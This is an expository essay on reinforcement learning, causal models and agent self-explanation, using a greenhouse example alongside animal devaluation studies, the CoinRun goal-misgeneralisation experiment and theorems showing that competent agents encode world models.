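# Agents that explain why they expect their actions to work: causal models, hypothesis testing and self-explanation

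## Reinforcement learning, causal models and explanations: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Programs trained this way play backgammon and Go and control robots. The method doesn't require the agent to work out why an action leads to reward, so a well-trained agent may still be unable to explain why it expected its actions to work.

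A small greenhouse makes the question concrete. Its temperature T, in degrees, follows the equation

T = B + 8H − 6V

where B is what the weather outside contributes, H is 1 if the heater works and 0 if it is dead, and V is 1 if the vent is open and 0 if it is closed. Normally B = 10, the heater works and the vent is open, so T = 10 + 8 − 6 = 12. An agent looks after the place. It can work the vent or have the heater replaced, and it earns a reward whenever T is at least 10. It can read the thermometer and see the vent, but it has no direct view of the heater's condition or of the weather.

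One night the thermometer reads 4. With the vent open, exactly two combinations produce that reading. Either the heater has failed on an ordinary night (10 + 0 − 6), or the heater works and it is much colder outside (2 + 8 − 6). Each is a causal hypothesis, a claim about what would happen under a stated intervention and through which variables. Replacing the heater would bring the temperature back to 12 under the first hypothesis and change nothing under the second.

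### Learning from reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule, learned or given, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

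An agent with the correct action values for the best policy can act perfectly by picking the action with the highest value in each state. It doesn't need to consult the transition function, which is the only part of the process that describes what actions do to the world. The action values reduce the effects of using a vent or heater to a single score.

To learn the scores, the agent has to try different actions, including ones that currently look worse. This is called exploration. In the simplest method, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

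In model-based learning, the agent learns to predict what its actions do and uses those predictions to choose between them. Model-free learning means learning which actions earn reward without learning a separate predictor of this kind. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats the model as an optional part of the agent. A model-free greenhouse agent might store only that closing the vent scores well at 4 degrees, while a model-based one would store something like the equation.

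However, "model-free" describes only the training. A policy trained this way might still encode a world model, in the broad sense of anything that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment, even if no component of the policy looks like a predictor.

### Causal models and interventions

The standard tool for writing down causes like those in the greenhouse is the structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define such a model by four parts: background variables, whose values are set outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the greenhouse, the weather and the heater's condition are background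 variables. The temperature and the vent are inside the model, and the vent's function is whatever rule its operator uses.

These equations describe causation in one direction only. In the greenhouse equation, T takes its value from the right-hand side. We can rearrange the equation to give V in terms of T, but that version would not describe causation, because warming the greenhouse with a stove does not open the vent.

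An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this by replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes. He writes closing the vent in this way as do(V = 0).

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, the philosopher James Woodward (1997) places further conditions on how a variable is set. An intervention on X to find out whether X affects Y must account for the whole change in X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Someone who shuts the vent and lights a stove at the same moment breaks the second condition, because the stove also affects the temperature, so the resulting temperature is little evidence of the vent's effect.

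Everyday data breaks the third condition. Suppose a gardener used to open the vent only on warm nights, when B was 20, and kept it shut when B was 10. With the heater working, the logbook shows 22 degrees on open-vent nights and 18 on closed-vent nights. The greenhouse is warmer when the vent is open, even though opening it always lowers the temperature by 6 degrees. Weather and vent are confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data, so the gardener cannot tell from the logbook which of them matters. An agent that explores by working the vent at random avoids this problem, as a randomised drug trial does, because a random choice has no tendency to coincide with warm weather.

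Two different models can also fit the same observations perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which X influences Y, and both X and Y influence Z:

Y = aX + e₁ and Z = bX + cY + e₂

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = (b + ac)X + (ce₁ + e₂), which no longer contains Y. Paired with the same equation for Y, this new equation implies exactly the same correlations among X, Y and Z as the original pair, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two pairs. But setting Y by hand changes Z in the original pair (so long as c is not zero) and has no effect on Z in the rewritten pair.

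The cold night in the greenhouse is a milder version of this problem, because the agent knows the equation and is unsure only of the values of B and H. An agent can therefore have the right causal structure and still not know what has gone wrong.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what we can infer from an observation, such as how likely it is that the heater is dead given a thermometer reading of 4. Intervention questions are about what will happen if somebody acts, such as by closing the vent. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen. For example, if the thermometer read 4 last night, what would it have read with a new heater?

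An example from Bareinboim and colleagues, about an invented drug, shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves everyone who has the resistance and nobody who lacks it. Doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a certain symptom, which only resistant people ever show.

In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. This association makes the drug look beneficial, but only because the treated patients were mostly the resistant ones. If a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would, so the intervention lowers survival by 15 percentage points. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and the answer is about 2%. No trial can measure that figure directly, since those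 patients are dead, and computing it requires the full model.

A theorem in the same chapter shows that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from a lower level leaves questions at the higher levels undetermined. More logbooks cannot settle these questions without some further assumption about how the greenhouse works.

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl complained that most learning machines operate in a purely statistical mode and so cannot even express what-if questions. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning higher, at the level of intervention. That seems right, within limits, because the agent acts and observes what follows. Deng and colleagues grant that such agents can sometimes estimate the effects of their own actions directly, but warn that spurious correlations can still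 mislead them, especially when they learn from records of past behaviour or cannot observe everything relevant. The greenhouse agent cannot observe everything relevant. Working the vent gives it good evidence about the vent, but that experience by itself is no evidence about what a new heater would do.

### What an explanation has to contain

Woodward holds that we explain something by showing how it would have been different if its conditions had been different. His main example is the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook derivation gives the strength of the field and shows how it would change with more charge on the wire or at a greater distance. It also shows that the field would not change if the wire were iron instead of copper. Explanation differs from prediction in this way. A barometer reading predicts storms quite well, but it does not explain them, because changing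 the reading by hand neither causes nor prevents a storm.

On this view, the relation behind an explanation must be invariant, meaning that it holds under some range of interventions, but it need not be a law of nature. The greenhouse equation is not a law, since a bigger vent would change the 6, but it can explain the temperature if it still holds when people open vents and swap heaters.

Woodward's paper deals only with general facts, such as regularities and averages, though he thought the account would extend to single events. An agent's explanation of one action on one night concerns a single event. Choosing the level of detail is another problem. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the early versions of the theory give no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a fine-grained physical one. A full account of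 the air molecules passing through the vent would also answer what-if questions, even though growers don't want that much detail.

Part of the remedy is to ask what the listener wanted to know. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveys research on how people explain things to one another and reports that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation, and it needs to include only the causes that made the difference between P and Q.

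The choice of foil affects which answers are good. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door shut, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

The greenhouse has the same trap. "Because it was too cold" explains why the agent closed the vent rather than doing nothing. It does not explain why it closed the vent rather than replacing the heater. A proper explanation of the action needs an expected outcome, the causal path that leads to it, and a contrast with another action, along these lines:

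- Closing the vent should bring the temperature to 10, which is enough for the reward.
- It should do so because an open vent costs 6 degrees, and closing it changes neither the weather nor the heater.
- Replacing the heater would bring the temperature to 12 if the old one is dead but leave it at 4 if the night is cold, whereas closing the vent gives 10 in both cases.

An agent could predict an action's outcome from a table of past results. Knowing the causal path to that outcome lets the agent, or anyone checking on it, deal with a changed situation. Deng and colleagues use the example of sailors and scurvy, where fruit protects health by providing vitamin C. A ship's cook who knows only that fruit works has no way to judge an unfamiliar food, but one who knows about the vitamin can ask whether the food contains it.

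The vent explanation is complete even though the agent does not know why the greenhouse is cold. An agent could be good at justifying its actions without ever trying to diagnose a fault. To diagnose this one, it would need an intervention whose result depends on which of the two hypotheses is true.

The level of causal reasoning an explanation needs also depends on whether it comes before or after the action. Miller puts why-questions at the top of Pearl's levels because they require imagining that the past had gone differently. That is true of explanations after the event. Before acting, the agent only has to compare what would follow from each available action, and predictions at the level of intervention are enough for that.

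### Having a model, acting on it and reporting it

Suppose the greenhouse agent prints the vent explanation word for word. Concluding from this that the agent understands the greenhouse and closed the vent for the reason given combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

An agent has a causal model if someone could recover from it correct predictions about interventions, including interventions it has never tried. It acts on the model if those predictions determine its choices. One test is to change the −6 in the agent's stored equation to +6, so that the equation predicts that opening the vent will warm the greenhouse. An agent that acts on its equation will start leaving the vent open on cold nights. If it keeps closing the vent, it wasn't using the equation, and something else, perhaps a table of action values, determined its choice. The agent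 reports the model if its statements describe the causal links the model contains. Many agents plan with an excellent model but output only the action.

Reporting is the easiest part to get wrong, because the system that explains need not be the system that decides. Miller recommends such a separation. He argues that an agent needs a "model of self", a more abstract record of its own decision-making kept only for explaining, and he accepts that it may only approximate the original. He also notes that "justification" is sometimes used to mean an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. For an agent that must give its reasons before acting, the word can have a stricter meaning, namely a statement of the outcome the agent expects and the causal links that should produce it.

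Even a justification in the stricter sense can be correct about the greenhouse and wrong about why the agent acted. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually determined the action, and a rationalisation if it is plausible but does not. "Closing the vent saves 6 degrees" is true however the agent chose its action. If the agent chose from a table of past rewards, the sentence is still good advice for the grower, but it is a rationalisation, and the grower can't rely on it to predict what the agent will do after somebody fits a bigger vent.

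## Learning by reward and acting from a model

One greenhouse agent closes the vent on cold nights because doing so has earned it reward before, and another because it predicts that closing the vent will warm the greenhouse enough. On ordinary cold nights the two agents behave the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart.

To tell whether an agent's choices depend on predictions or on past rewards, someone has to change the situation so that the old action is no longer rewarded, tell the agent, and see what it does before it receives or misses any new reward. An agent that uses predictions can change its behaviour at once if those predictions cover the change. One that relies on past rewards will keep taking the old action until new rewards correct it.

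### A colder night in the greenhouse

The thermometer reads 4 with the vent open, and the cause is either a dead heater or cold weather. Suppose the agent closes the vent, the weather then turns colder by 4 degrees, and the agent finally has the heater replaced. The two hypotheses imply these temperatures:

| Situation | If the heater is dead | If the weather is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Vent open | 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 | 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 |
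| Vent closed | 10 + 0 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Vent closed, B lower by 4 | 6 + 0 = 6 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Heater replaced as well | 6 + 8 = 14 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

After closing the vent, a reward learner records a success and does nothing more. The success isn't evidence about the heater, because it would have happened either way.

When B falls by 4, the reward stops. The only remedy in the agent's record is closing the vent, which it has already done, and the record gives it no reason to replace the heater. With the equation, the agent can calculate that opening the vent would cool the greenhouse to 0, while a new heater would raise the temperature to 14 if the old one had failed and leave it at 6 if not. Replacing the heater is therefore the only action that might restore the reward. If the temperature stays at 6 after the replacement, the agent learns that the weather caused the drop and that none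 of its actions will restore the reward.

The reward learner would probably learn to replace the heater too, by trying things. Suppose it replaces the heater at random one night, the heater was in fact dead, and the reward returns. It then records a second success, for a reading of 6 with the vent shut. But a hard frost can produce the same reading, and then the agent will throw away a working heater. If the heater is at fault on 3 out of 10 such nights, the score for replacing it will settle near 0.3 of a reward. That average is correct, but the agent can't tell from it whether the heater is dead on a particular night. An agent with the equation can take into account that it fitted a new heater last week. Any repair made without a diagnosis has this weakness, including those that language-model agents make to faults they cannot identify.

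### What each kind of agent stores

Q-learning is a common model-free method, and Sutton and Barto's textbook covers it in detail. After each action the agent changes one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed action a in state s, and s′ is the state that came next. The maximum over the actions a′ available in s′ is the agent's current best score for that state. The discount factor is γ, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the action's result and its stored score, and the agent moves the score part of the way towards the result.

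If each night in the greenhouse is a complete task, there is no next state and the γ term is zero. With a reward of 1 and an α of 0.5, the score for closing the vent at 4 degrees rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three successful nights. These scores are the same whether the heater is dead or the weather is cold, and the temperature of 10 degrees is not used to calculate them. In longer tasks, the next state enters the calculation only through its score, and the agent then discards the state.

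A reward learner expects a certain total reward from each action, and the action's value is that prediction. It could report that closing the vent has a value of 0.875, but it could not infer from that number that the greenhouse will get warmer.

A model-based agent uses the same nights to estimate the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), for instance by counting how often each next state followed each action. It then calculates the scores when it needs them:

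Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states, and R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′. What the action does is now represented separately from what the result is worth, so one can change without the other.

Suppose the grower switches to a crop that must stay below 8 degrees, and tells both agents. On the next night at 4 degrees, the planner predicts that closing the vent would raise the temperature to 10, so it leaves the vent open. The Q-learner closes it and earns no reward. Its score for closing falls by half each night, to 0.44, then 0.22, but stays above the 0 it has stored for leaving the vent open. It will not switch until a random exploratory action leaves the vent open and earns a reward.

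However, a planner that has only counted which reading followed which action does no better than the Q-learner on the colder night, because it has no record of a heater being replaced at 6 degrees. To predict "14 or 6", it needs a model that treats the heater and the weather as separate causes. The models that agents use range from a table of past transitions to a full set of structural equations, and only agents with models closer to the structural equations can work out the effects of actions they have never tried.

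The policy and the model do not have to be separate, either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a policy as predicting the next action from what has happened so far, and a forward dynamics model as predicting what an action will lead to. Both follow from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations, so one network can learn both. Proofs also show that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, however it was trained. Testing what an agent does is therefore safer than relying on the name of its training method.

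Looking up a stored score takes much less computation than planning. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan describe a trade-off between computational simplicity and the flexible, efficient use of experience. They argue that the brain has both systems that use stored scores and systems that plan, and that these compete to control behaviour.

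### Making the outcome worthless

A rat might press a lever because pressing has been rewarded with food before, or because it expects the food and wants it. Adams and Dickinson (1981) distinguished these explanations in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then taught one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, with pressing now producing no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group.

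The final test had to be run without food, because if pressing had delivered it, the rats could have learned from its bad taste to stop pressing, as a Q-learner would. Without it, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. The second group shows that the aversion treatment hadn't simply made rats sluggish, and Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

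An action value for pressing the lever can't produce this result, because it holds no information about which food the lever delivers. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) therefore counts devaluation studies among the evidence for model-based planning. The model may be very simple. A rat can pass a devaluation test if it has learned only that the lever leads to that food, with no idea of how the lever works.

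The same animal can also pass early in training and fail later. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies in which devaluation reduced responding after moderate training but not after extensive training. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the value of its outcome, and a habit if it persists regardless of that value. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler method and found goal-directed pressing in mice with limited training. The mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned in training than after filling up on a different one.

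An animal may even know that a food is bad and keep working for it. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation, learned an aversion to the food they had been earning. They then visited the food tray less often but kept pressing the lever. The rats given no further drug began to press less only after pressing delivered the food again.

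A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After an injection that made them ill, the rats performed the second action less often but the first just as often. Only rats that had tasted the sugar water again since the illness performed the first action less. A rat may therefore keep working for something because it has not yet found out that it now dislikes it. A passed test can also mislead, since Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a more automatic attraction to the sugar water rather than to a judgement of its worth.

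Devaluation tests only the desire behind a reasoned action, not the belief. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 criterion that we should explain an animal's action by its reasons only if experiments show that it comes from a desire combined with a belief about what the action does. To test the belief, experimenters change what the action does. In one of the paper's examples, a pigeon has learned that a small light comes before food, and it pecks the light. The experimenter then makes pecking cancel the food. The bird pecks, gets nothing and eventually stops. The light then comes before food again, and the bird goes back to pecking. Heyes and Dickinson show one pigeon completing this cycle twice in 40 trials.

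The pigeon pecks because it associates the light with food, and the effect of pecking never comes to control its behaviour. In normal life, an observer could not tell which of the two was controlling the pecking. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution makes unreasoned behaviour look rational in natural conditions, so the only way to tell whether behaviour is reasoned is to observe it where actions have unusual effects.

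### Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) draws the same contrast with two imaginary kinds of creature. He calls the first kind Skinnerian, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A Skinnerian creature tries various actions until one works, and an inborn reinforcement mechanism makes it repeat that action. Dennett remarks that this is fine as long as an early error doesn't kill the creature.

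A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, rejects the worst options before trying them. In Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment, something in its head that favours mostly the same actions as the real world would. Dennett argues that this inner environment must contain a lot of information about the outer one, because otherwise it could not select well. It does not have to be a replica. For example, a Popperian greenhouse agent could use one equation to reject opening the vent at 6 degrees, without simulating the air.

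In a later reply, *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls these creatures deliberate caricatures and places real animals between them. His example is the rat that learns to avoid a taste after a single illness. The rat updates as quickly as if it had a model, but experimenters can easily trick it because it relies so heavily on one kind of cue. Experimenters use the same kind of learning to devalue food, so learning to avoid the food doesn't show that a rat plans. The evidence for planning has to come from how the rat uses the lever.

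### Exploration and experiment

A Popperian creature tests possible actions against its model. The greenhouse agent can't learn this way whether the heater is dead, because its model allows for both possibilities, so it has to act to find out.

An agent explores to find actions that earn more reward, whereas an experiment is an action chosen to decide between hypotheses. A discriminating experiment is an intervention whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. On the first cold night, closing the vent works well as a remedy, but it doesn't help decide between the hypotheses because the result would be the same whichever is true. Replacing the heater with the vent open is a good experiment, since the temperature rises only if the old heater was dead, but it risks that night's reward.

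A Q-learner that is exploring might also replace the heater by chance and see the same rise to 12 degrees. It would then raise its score for replacing the heater at a reading of 4. An agent that is testing hypotheses concludes that the old heater was dead and the weather is ordinary, which also changes its predictions for other actions. It now expects 18 degrees if it closes the vent, rather than the 10 that the cold-weather hypothesis predicts.

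### Would an ideal reward maximiser experiment anyway?

A serious objection to this contrast is that a perfect reward maximiser would run experiments whenever the information was worth having. On this view, seeking reward and seeking causes differ only in degree.

The argument rests on the Bayes-adaptive formulation of reinforcement learning. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it gives each possibility a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule after every observation. Its choice then depends on its beliefs b as well as on the state s, and the value of acting as well as possible satisfies

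V(s, b) = max E[ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

where the maximum is over actions and b′ is the agent's updated beliefs. An action that earns little now can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs that allow better choices later. The agent needs no separate curiosity. Zhu's objective for a generalist agent is the same in substance. It asks for the policy with the highest expected reward across many environments, where nobody tells the agent which one it is in and the policy can use everything the agent has seen and done so far.

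Some made-up costs show how this works. The vent is shut, the thermometer reads 6, and the cold will last 10 more nights. Each night at 10 degrees or above is worth 1, a new heater costs 4, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the heater is dead or working. It can also switch the heater off for a few minutes and watch the thermometer, at a cost of 0.5. With a working heater the reading falls to −2, and with a dead one it stays at 6. Ignoring discounting, the agent has three plans to compare:

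- Doing nothing earns 0.
- Replacing the heater straight away earns 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average.
- Testing first, and replacing the heater only if it is dead, earns 0.5 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 = 2.5.

The plan that earns the most reward here begins with an experiment, but with different numbers it might not. If the agent is already 95% sure that the heater is dead, replacing it immediately earns 5.5, while testing first earns 5.2. If only 4 cold nights remain, a new heater would cost as much as it could earn, so doing nothing is best.

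On the first night, if the agent expects no colder weather, closing the vent earns every available reward under both hypotheses. An ideal maximiser will then never find out whether the heater is dead, which is correct by its own standard because knowing would earn it no extra reward. It therefore cannot tell a grower why the greenhouse is cold.

The objection also assumes an agent that can carry out the calculation. Its initial beliefs must give the true cause some probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. It must also remember its test results, so a policy that receives only the current thermometer reading can't use earlier ones. The exact calculation is feasible only in small problems, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. The Q-learner above has no beliefs to update, but a policy with memory, trained across many varied environments, may approximate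 the calculation.

A reward objective does not rule out experiments, and an ideal agent would run some. But an agent trained on reward may not run them, and even an ideal agent will ignore any causal question whose answer would not change what it does.

### CoinRun: reward for the wrong reason

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows what can happen when training leaves a causal question open. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game from the screen image, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

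Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded.

Success rates alone can hide the failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it 55.50% of the time anyway. Learning to avoid monsters and lava might explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

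The cause is confounding, as in the gardener's logbook. In training, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so "the coin gives the reward" and "the end of the level gives the reward" predicted the same rewards. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn, which here appears to have been moving right. The agent was wrong about what produced the reward, but it still handled jumping and enemies well. Dennett describes something similar in beavers, which hate the sound of running water. When a researcher played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

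Placing the coin at random in even a small share of training levels helps break the confounding. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In both cases the researchers supplied the evidence that broke the confounding by changing the training levels, so the agent didn't have to look for it.

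These are small networks from several years ago, and Langosco and colleagues gave them no memory and no practice on the changed levels, so the result is weak evidence about what current agents would do. It does show that an agent can earn a high reward when two causal hypotheses are equally well supported, and still behave as if one of them were settled. An agent that kept both open could simply have touched the coin whenever it lay on its path and, if the level did not end, carried on to the right.

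## Whether a capable agent must have a causal model

The CoinRun agent earned high rewards in training even though its policy followed the wrong cause of those rewards, and moving the coin exposed the mistake. To keep succeeding through many such changes, an agent might need the right causal model, or a large stock of good habits might be enough.

AI researchers have argued for decades about whether a capable agent needs a causal model. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model. A robot can look at the world whenever it needs to, so continuous sensing and acting can replace an explicit internal model. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could arise this way. Pearl, by contrast, has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, an argument Richens and Everitt cite in *Robust Agents Learn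 Causal World Models* (2024).

Successful programs of both kinds exist, so examples don't settle the question. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 was an early attempt at a proof. People usually interpret it as showing that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller chooses its actions deterministically. A controller that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, even though it doesn't model the system.

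Both newer papers prove a stronger result. If an agent is competent enough across enough situations, someone could reconstruct how its environment works from the agent's policy alone. The situations are different environments in the first paper and different goals in the second.

### Competence in changed environments

Richens and Everitt's proof covers only "unmediated" tasks, in which the agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment. The greenhouse agent's task doesn't qualify, because closing the vent changes the temperature. An adviser's task is unmediated if it only bets each evening on whether the greenhouse will be warm (10 degrees or more) or cold. Suppose the adviser earns 1 for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong one.

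The theorem makes three further assumptions about the adviser:

- Its best bet depends on the state of the environment, so at least some changes would alter it.
- Other people can intervene on any variable in the environment, or choose at random between several interventions, and they tell the adviser what they are doing.
- The adviser bets well under every such intervention without any practice. Its regret, meaning the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best possible policy, is never more than δ.

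If δ is zero, then in almost all environments the adviser's bets determine the whole causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the reward. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment in which a variable changes how much the temperature varies but never which decision is best. If δ is small but not zero, the reconstruction contains errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

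The proof looks for the point at which the best decision flips. Suppose we want to know p, the probability that the greenhouse will be warm if someone shuts the vent. We tell the adviser that someone will shut the vent with probability q and will otherwise heat the air directly, which guarantees warmth. The overall probability of warmth is then

qp + (1 − q)

and a perfect adviser bets on "warm" when this is above one half. We start with q at 0 and raise it until the bet changes. If it changes at q = 0.625, then 0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5, so p is 0.2. (If p is above one half, the same trick works with cooling in place of heating.) Doing this again for an open vent gives a second probability, and a difference between the two shows that the vent affects the temperature. At no stage does the adviser have to state a probability.

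The same method can work backwards to the causes of those causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must account for how the outcome's direct causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on.

The theorem may assume what it is meant to prove, because an adviser that bets correctly under every intervention on every variable can already answer a great many causal questions. Richens and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote to the later paper, where they call good behaviour under interventions "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". Still, although the bets are only about warmth, we can work out from them how variables that the adviser may never observe, such as the weather and the heater's condition, affect each other. Richens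 and Everitt find this surprising, and it shows how much information good decisions carry. But we can use the theorem to draw conclusions about a particular agent only if someone has checked that the agent stays competent under all those interventions.

The theorem also does not show that training by reward will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but warn that this may not be enough. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, the agent cannot learn which is right. The CoinRun agent had this problem as long as the coin stayed in the same place.

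### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as the death of a crop. It sees the current state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

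The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then reaching another state. It can also be a set of such sequences, any one of which the agent may complete. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

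Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Theorem 1 says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof gets its estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the greenhouse heater has an unreliable igniter that lights on 70% of presses. The agent's goal is either to open the vent and then have the igniter light at most k times in 10 presses, or to close the vent and then have it light more than k times. The vent has no effect on the igniter and only shows which option the agent has chosen. The agent can't affect how often the igniter lights either, so the best it can do is choose the more probable option.

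With k = 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 65%, so a perfect agent closes the vent. With k = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 62%, so it opens the vent. The choice switches at k = 7, near the middle of the distribution, so the algorithm's estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, compared with the true value of 0.7.

The bound shrinks with depth because more presses give a finer estimate. Each press uses two sub-goals, one for returning to the starting state and pressing, and one for the result. The opening move adds one more, so N presses make a goal of depth 2N + 1.

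The choices of a less competent agent give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose an option that is only half as probable as the better one. In the igniter example, it could then switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. At depth 11, the estimate could therefore be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too imprecise to be much of a model. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound doesn't fall to 0.07 until depth 901. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on long enough goals.

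The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the heater breaks down on 1% of nights. At depth 101, with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of a breakdown. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating breakdowns as impossible, and then it could never diagnose one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 is about myopic agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent need not encode any transition probabilities.

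To choose well one step ahead, an agent needs only a ranking of its actions. If closing the vent is more likely than any other action to bring the temperature to 10 degrees, the agent should close it, whether the chance of success is 90% or 20%. The proof of this uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so nobody can infer anything about them from the policy.

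The Q-learner that treats each night in the greenhouse as a complete task is in this position. It can act perfectly using only the ranking. A myopic agent may still have a model, but its good performance is no evidence of one.

Looking further ahead isn't enough by itself, either, because the theorem requires competence at many goals, and a Q-learner that plays a single long game pursues only one. The proof uses only a small family of goals, but they must include the right either-or choices about each transition.

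### A world model is not always a causal model

Theorem 1 recovers a world model, which predicts the next state after each action. This model contains some causal information because it covers actions the agent could take, but it may leave out causal links between things that change together.

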